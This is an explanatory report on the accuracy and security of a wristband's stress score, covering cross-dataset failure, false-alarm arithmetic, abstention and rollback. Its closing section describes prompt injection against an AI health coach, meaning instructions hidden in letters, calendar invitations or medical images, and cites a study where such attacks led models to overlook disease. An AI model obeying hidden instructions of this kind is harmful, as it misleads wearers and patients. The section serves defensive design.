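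### Models that work in one laboratory

Published accuracy figures are often much higher than the Garmin results, but they seldom hold up in new settings. Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows*, used three public collections of recordings from the same model of research wristband. In WESAD, volunteers did a stressful speaking task in a laboratory. Stress-Predict used a colour-naming test and a gentler interview, and the third collection followed 15 hospital nurses at work. For each collection, they trained a simple model on the other two and measured how often it gave a stressful stretch of recording a higher score than a calm one. The rate was 89% on WESAD, 56% on Stress-Predict and 54% on the nurses' recordings, compared with 50% for guessing.

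At its normal setting, the model flagged 58.3% of the nurses' stressful periods and 53.5% of the others. At those rates, about 81% of flagged periods were stressful, compared with about 80% of all labelled periods, so an alert added almost no information.

Adding movement data improved the models within each collection but usually made them worse on a new one, because they had partly learned to recognise each experiment's tasks. The WESAD volunteers moved more during the stressful task, so movement alone distinguished stress from calm 83% of the time. In Stress-Predict, where people mostly sat through the tasks, movement alone did no better than guessing.

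*Contextual discriminant validity in wearable stress research across activity and datasets* (Chen, Tang and Zhou, 2026) separated stress from exercise using data from people who played a calm or a stressful video game on an exercise bike. Cycling at 24 km/h raised heart rate by about 9 beats a minute compared with not pedalling. The stressful game raised it by less than 2 beats a minute, and the true effect could have been zero.

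*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful picture. It compared 16 kinds of model on 19 public datasets of PPG and skin conductance, the hypothetical wristband's two main bodily signals. The models classified arousal as high or low and feelings as positive or negative. The best model's F1 score for each dataset and signal ranged from 0.30 to 0.98. Models trained on recordings from everyday life reached 0.79 on laboratory data, which suggests that they can work in new settings. But 0.79 is the best result among several models, and a company couldn't know in advance which model would do best. On everyday datasets left out of training, the best score was only 0.49.

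The choice of comparison matters too. In *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*, Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025) asked 12 teams to predict how people felt, moment by moment, as they watched emotional videos. Every team beat random guessing in all four kinds of test, but the teams beat a constant prediction, the average rating in the training data, in only 22 of the 48 tests. When the test used a different video meant to produce the same emotion, three of the 12 teams beat that constant.

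Personal calibration might help, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (Irfan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) used ECGs to distinguish positive from negative emotions. Its model was right 95.6% of the time for people it had trained on and 69.9% of the time for new people. But for the people it had trained on, the training and test segments came from the same recordings, so the model may have recognised the recording rather than the emotion. A fairer test would train the model on a person's data from one day and test it on their data from another.

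However, *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning* (2026) used ECGs from 127 people and found that its models could recognise kinds of mental stress that were not in their training data. So stress does leave traces in the heartbeat, at least in chest recordings made under controlled conditions. The company would still have to show that its wristband can detect those traces in ordinary life.

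Until it has done so, the app should call its score "body load" instead of "stress" and describe it as a comparison with the wearer's usual readings. This would also make the score a less attractive target, because an employer or insurer has little reason to act on such a vague measure.

### How much people trust the number

Wearers may trust a precise-looking number more than they should. *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust them* (Boxall, 2026) describes a British poll of 2,000 adults in which 60% said they had looked at health data from a wearable and not understood it. More than 60% searched online for answers, while 28% consulted a medical professional. The poll is stronger evidence of confusion than of excess trust, but someone who doesn't understand a reading is less able to notice that it is false.

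Experts can be too trusting as well. Eiko Fried, who worked on the Garmin study, told Leiden University (2025) that many researchers believe wearables can replace questionnaires and call the devices' data "objective". He objects to the word because the data contain errors and gaps.

Doctors seem more cautious. The American Medical Association's *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables* reports a 2026 survey of more than 2,200 physicians in six countries. Most saw some clinical benefit in data from wearables, but no more than 6% in any country said their workplace had fully integrated them. Their worries included accuracy and false alerts. When Boxall showed his own readings to doctors, nurses and paramedics, they all told him such devices weren't very reliable.

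### A measure for each point of attack

| Where an attacker could interfere | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Training recordings and downloaded encoders | Known contributors, records of origin, and screening of recordings and labels |
| Sensors | Shielding, and checks that the signals fit together |
| Wristband, phone and servers | Signed updates, and proof of identity before any data moves |
| Input to the model | Adversarial training, tested with adaptive attacks |
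| An individual score | Declining to answer, and limits on what one reading can trigger |
| Actions based on the score | Confirmation from the wearer |
| Updates and learning after release | Monitoring, gradual release and rollback |
| The coach | Strict limits on what it can read and do |

As with the hospital monitor, the company should spend on signed updates and good sensor contact before adversarial training, because an outsider gains little by making a stranger's wristband report stress. If an employer or insurer started using the scores, wearers themselves would have a reason to cheat, and the company would have to reconsider this order.

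### Ten attacks in a million readings

The company might consider a detector that warns staff about attacks. Suppose attackers alter 10 of the day's 1,000,000 readings, and the detector catches 95% of altered readings and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. On an average day it raises

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If staff spent two minutes on each, checking a day's alarms would take 333 hours, a full working day for about 42 people. Sending the alarms to wearers would be no better, because each person would get nearly five false tampering warnings a day and would soon ignore them.

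Catching more attacks would hardly help, because even a detector that caught all 10 would raise about 10,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one normal reading in 105,000.

Requiring three flagged readings in a row would reduce false alarms, but by much less than if they were independent. Three independent false alarms in a row would occur about once in a million tries (0.01³), or about once a day. But false alarms tend to cluster, because a strap that is loose at noon is probably still loose at 12:03. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or about 2,500 false alarms a day. The rule would also miss any attack that lasted only one or two readings.

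A better use for this detector is to discard suspicious readings automatically. Each wearer would lose about five of the day's 480 readings, which would do little harm. The detector would still remove most of the altered readings. Staff would investigate only when many wearers lost readings at the same time.

### Declining to answer

The app should withhold the stress score if the pulse signal is poor, the wearer is moving, the signals are inconsistent with each other or the model's confidence is low. According to *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* (2026), Garmin's watches already stop estimating stress when they detect physical activity, to avoid mistaking exertion for stress.

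Suppose the model would be right on 700 of 1,000 readings. If the app withholds the 400 answers the model is least confident about, and 510 of the other 600 are right, accuracy rises from 70% to 85% and the wearer sees 90 wrong answers instead of 300. But the app then answers only 60% of the time. A company that advertises the 85% should publish the 60% beside it, because almost any model can look accurate if it answers only the easiest cases.

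This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. On the nurses' recordings, the two models whose calibration Kwon and colleagues reported were off by an average of 24 and 38 percentage points. A confidence threshold chosen in a laboratory could therefore fail in a hospital, so the company would have to check it in each setting where it sells the wristband.

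Withholding scores during movement can also leave out the hours that matter most. Kwon and colleagues cite a small study of nurses' shifts in which 27% of the time counted as active by accelerometer, but 87% did by heart rate. An accelerometer rule would keep the scores for most of the shift, while a heart rate rule would keep very few, so a daily average would mostly describe the nurse's breaks. The app should show the gaps and give no daily summary if too much of the day is missing.

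An adaptive attacker can still make the model produce a wrong score with high confidence, or use false movement to make the app withhold scores. The app must therefore never treat a missing score as a calm one. It should record why it withheld each score, so that staff can tell a morning run from hours of unexplained interference.

### Limits on a single reading

Some false readings will still get through, so no single reading should have much effect on the app's advice. The app could base its advice on the median of the past hour's 20 readings, which is the middle value when they are sorted. If 19 genuine readings are all 30 and an attacker makes the other one 100, the average rises to 33.5 but the median stays at 30. The attacker would have to falsify ten of the 20 readings to change the median.

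The median also reacts slowly to real changes, and a sudden rise takes about half an hour to show. This delay is acceptable for advice about taking a break, but not for a device that has to react within minutes.

The company should also decide in advance what the score can trigger. A high median could trigger a question to the wearer or a suggested breathing exercise. It should never trigger a message to an employer, a change in a dose of medicine or a change in an insurance premium. The company should build these limits into the software, outside the model, so that an attacker who fools the model can't remove them. The limits also protect wearers from the model's ordinary errors, which make up most of the problem.

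### Asking the wearer

Before the app suggests anything, it can ask how the wearer feels. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (Harry, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2026) found that, among university students, very short written prompts about feelings made wearable data easier to interpret and took little effort. The app should ask before it shows the score, since someone who has just read "high" may start to feel stressed or give an answer that matches the score.

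The app also needs to ask at random times. If it asks only after high scores, the company will learn about false alarms but not about stress that the wristband missed. The nurses' recordings may have this weakness. An algorithm picked out possible stressful events, and the nurses judged them at the end of their shifts. They could add events that the algorithm had missed, but none of them did. The algorithm probably missed some, so the nurses may have lacked the time or energy to add them.

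If the wearer reports feeling calm when the stress score is high, the app should accept the wearer's answer. It shouldn't retrain the model on a single answer, though, because an attacker who took over an account could supply false ones. Asking the wearer also fails when the wearer is the attacker. An employee who wants to look calm can alter the signal and give a matching answer, so an employer would need other evidence, such as a conversation with a supervisor or doctor.

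### Three layers that fail together

Suppose an attack has to get past a check on the signals, a model trained to resist attacks, and the wearer's own answer, and each of these layers stops 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

With ten attacks a day, one would succeed about every 100 days.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks come from someone who has taken over the app. This attacker can skip the signal check, replace the model's output and invent the wearer's answer, so all three layers fail together. For each layer to stop 90% of all attacks, it must stop about 94.7% of the rest. Of those other attacks, almost none get past all three, but the total is still

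0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

One attack now succeeds every two days, 50 times as many as before. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each layer stops 90% of attacks in both cases.

The layers are less likely to fail together if they don't share a weak point. For example, the signal check could run on the wristband's own chip, so that someone who controls only the phone can't switch it off. The company's testers also need to attack the whole system, with full knowledge of every layer, and count how many attacks get through. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates could make the system look much safer than such a test would.

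### After release

The company can't inspect a million readings a day, but it can watch for changes across many wearers. It can track the share of readings withheld, the average score at each time of day, and how often wearers disagree with the app. If the app normally withholds 1% of readings, that is 10,000 a day. If readings were independent, the daily count would usually stay within about 200 of that figure, but in practice it would vary more because a single loose strap affects many readings. Ten scattered attacks would not be noticeable amid that variation, but an attack that made the app withhold every reading from 1% of wearers for a whole day would roughly double the count.

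Some changes have causes other than attacks. Siepe and colleagues found a weaker link between the watch's score and reported stress in the two groups of students they studied in summer, and could only guess why. A company that launched in winter might see a similar change in June and suspect an attack. Comparing wearers with different software versions, phones and climates would help narrow down the cause.

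Staff should also run the same set of stored recordings through the released model every day. Because the recordings stay the same, a different score means that the software has changed. This check won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the recordings contains the trigger.

New models should go to about 1% of wearers first. If the figures worsen, the company can return to the previous model (rollback). However, an attacker could use rollback to reinstall an old version with a known flaw. Checking the signature isn't enough to prevent this, because the old version's signature is still valid. The wristband should also store the lowest version number it will accept. To roll back, the company should put the old model in a new signed package that keeps the latest security fixes.

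Rollback has to cover data too. If the wristband learns each wearer's usual pulse, a faulty update or a slow attack can distort that baseline, and restoring the old model won't repair it. The company should keep dated copies of each baseline so it can restore one from before the update or attack. If it has also kept the raw signals, it can recalculate the affected scores. Storing these signals creates a privacy risk, so the company might delete them after 30 days and accept that it can't correct older scores.

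Wearers need to hear about such problems in plain language. For example, a notice could say that an update made evening scores too high between 3 and 5 May, that the company has removed those scores, and that anyone who showed them to a doctor should mention the error. If the company suspects an attack, it should say so without waiting for proof of who did it. The everyday screens should be just as direct. Boxall complains that Google puts the limits of its blood-pressure feature in the small print. This wristband's main screen could show the message "Your pulse is faster than usual for you at this time of day. Exercise, heat, illness or excitement can also cause this."

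### A coach that reads the data

Boxall names Google's Health Coach and Oura's Advisor as AI assistants that interpret data from wearables. Such a coach makes a weak score more persuasive. A language model given only the number 82 can write a fluent explanation of why the wearer had a stressful afternoon, even if the wearer had just climbed some stairs. *The rise of super-emotional intelligence* proposes that a system should carry its uncertainty through to its actions. Here, this means the app sends the coach a range of plausible values with each score and a reason for each missing one, and never sends scores it has withheld.

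Attackers can also manipulate the coach without involving the sensors. A language model receives both its instructions and the wearer's records as text, so it can process a sentence in a record as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. An attacker could hide such a sentence from the wearer in an imported medical letter, a calendar invitation or the description of a shared workout.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on four leading models that could read images. They hid instructions in medical images, sometimes as text too faint for people to notice easily. All four models were vulnerable, and some attacks led the models to overlook visible signs of disease. Those models are now old and the study didn't involve wristbands, so its success rates are a poor guide to how a current coach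 would perform. However, a coach has the same underlying weakness because it also reads material that other people have written.

Adversarial training of the stress model doesn't help here, since the scores can be genuine. Telling the coach to ignore instructions in records may reduce the risk, but a cleverly worded instruction could still fool it. Limiting what the coach receives is safer. Ordinary software can pass on the scores as numbers in fixed fields, which leaves no room for a hidden sentence. The wearer can answer questions by tapping a scale, although this loses some of the detail of short written answers.

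If the company lets the coach read letters or notes, it should assume that some will contain hostile text and restrict what the coach can do. A coach that can only display advice might still give bad advice, but it can't send the wearer's records to a stranger. Any message to a doctor should go out only after the wearer has seen the full text and the recipient's name on a screen the coach doesn't control. The app should also log which documents the coach read before each answer, so that staff can trace a harmful answer to its source and warn other wearers who received the same document.
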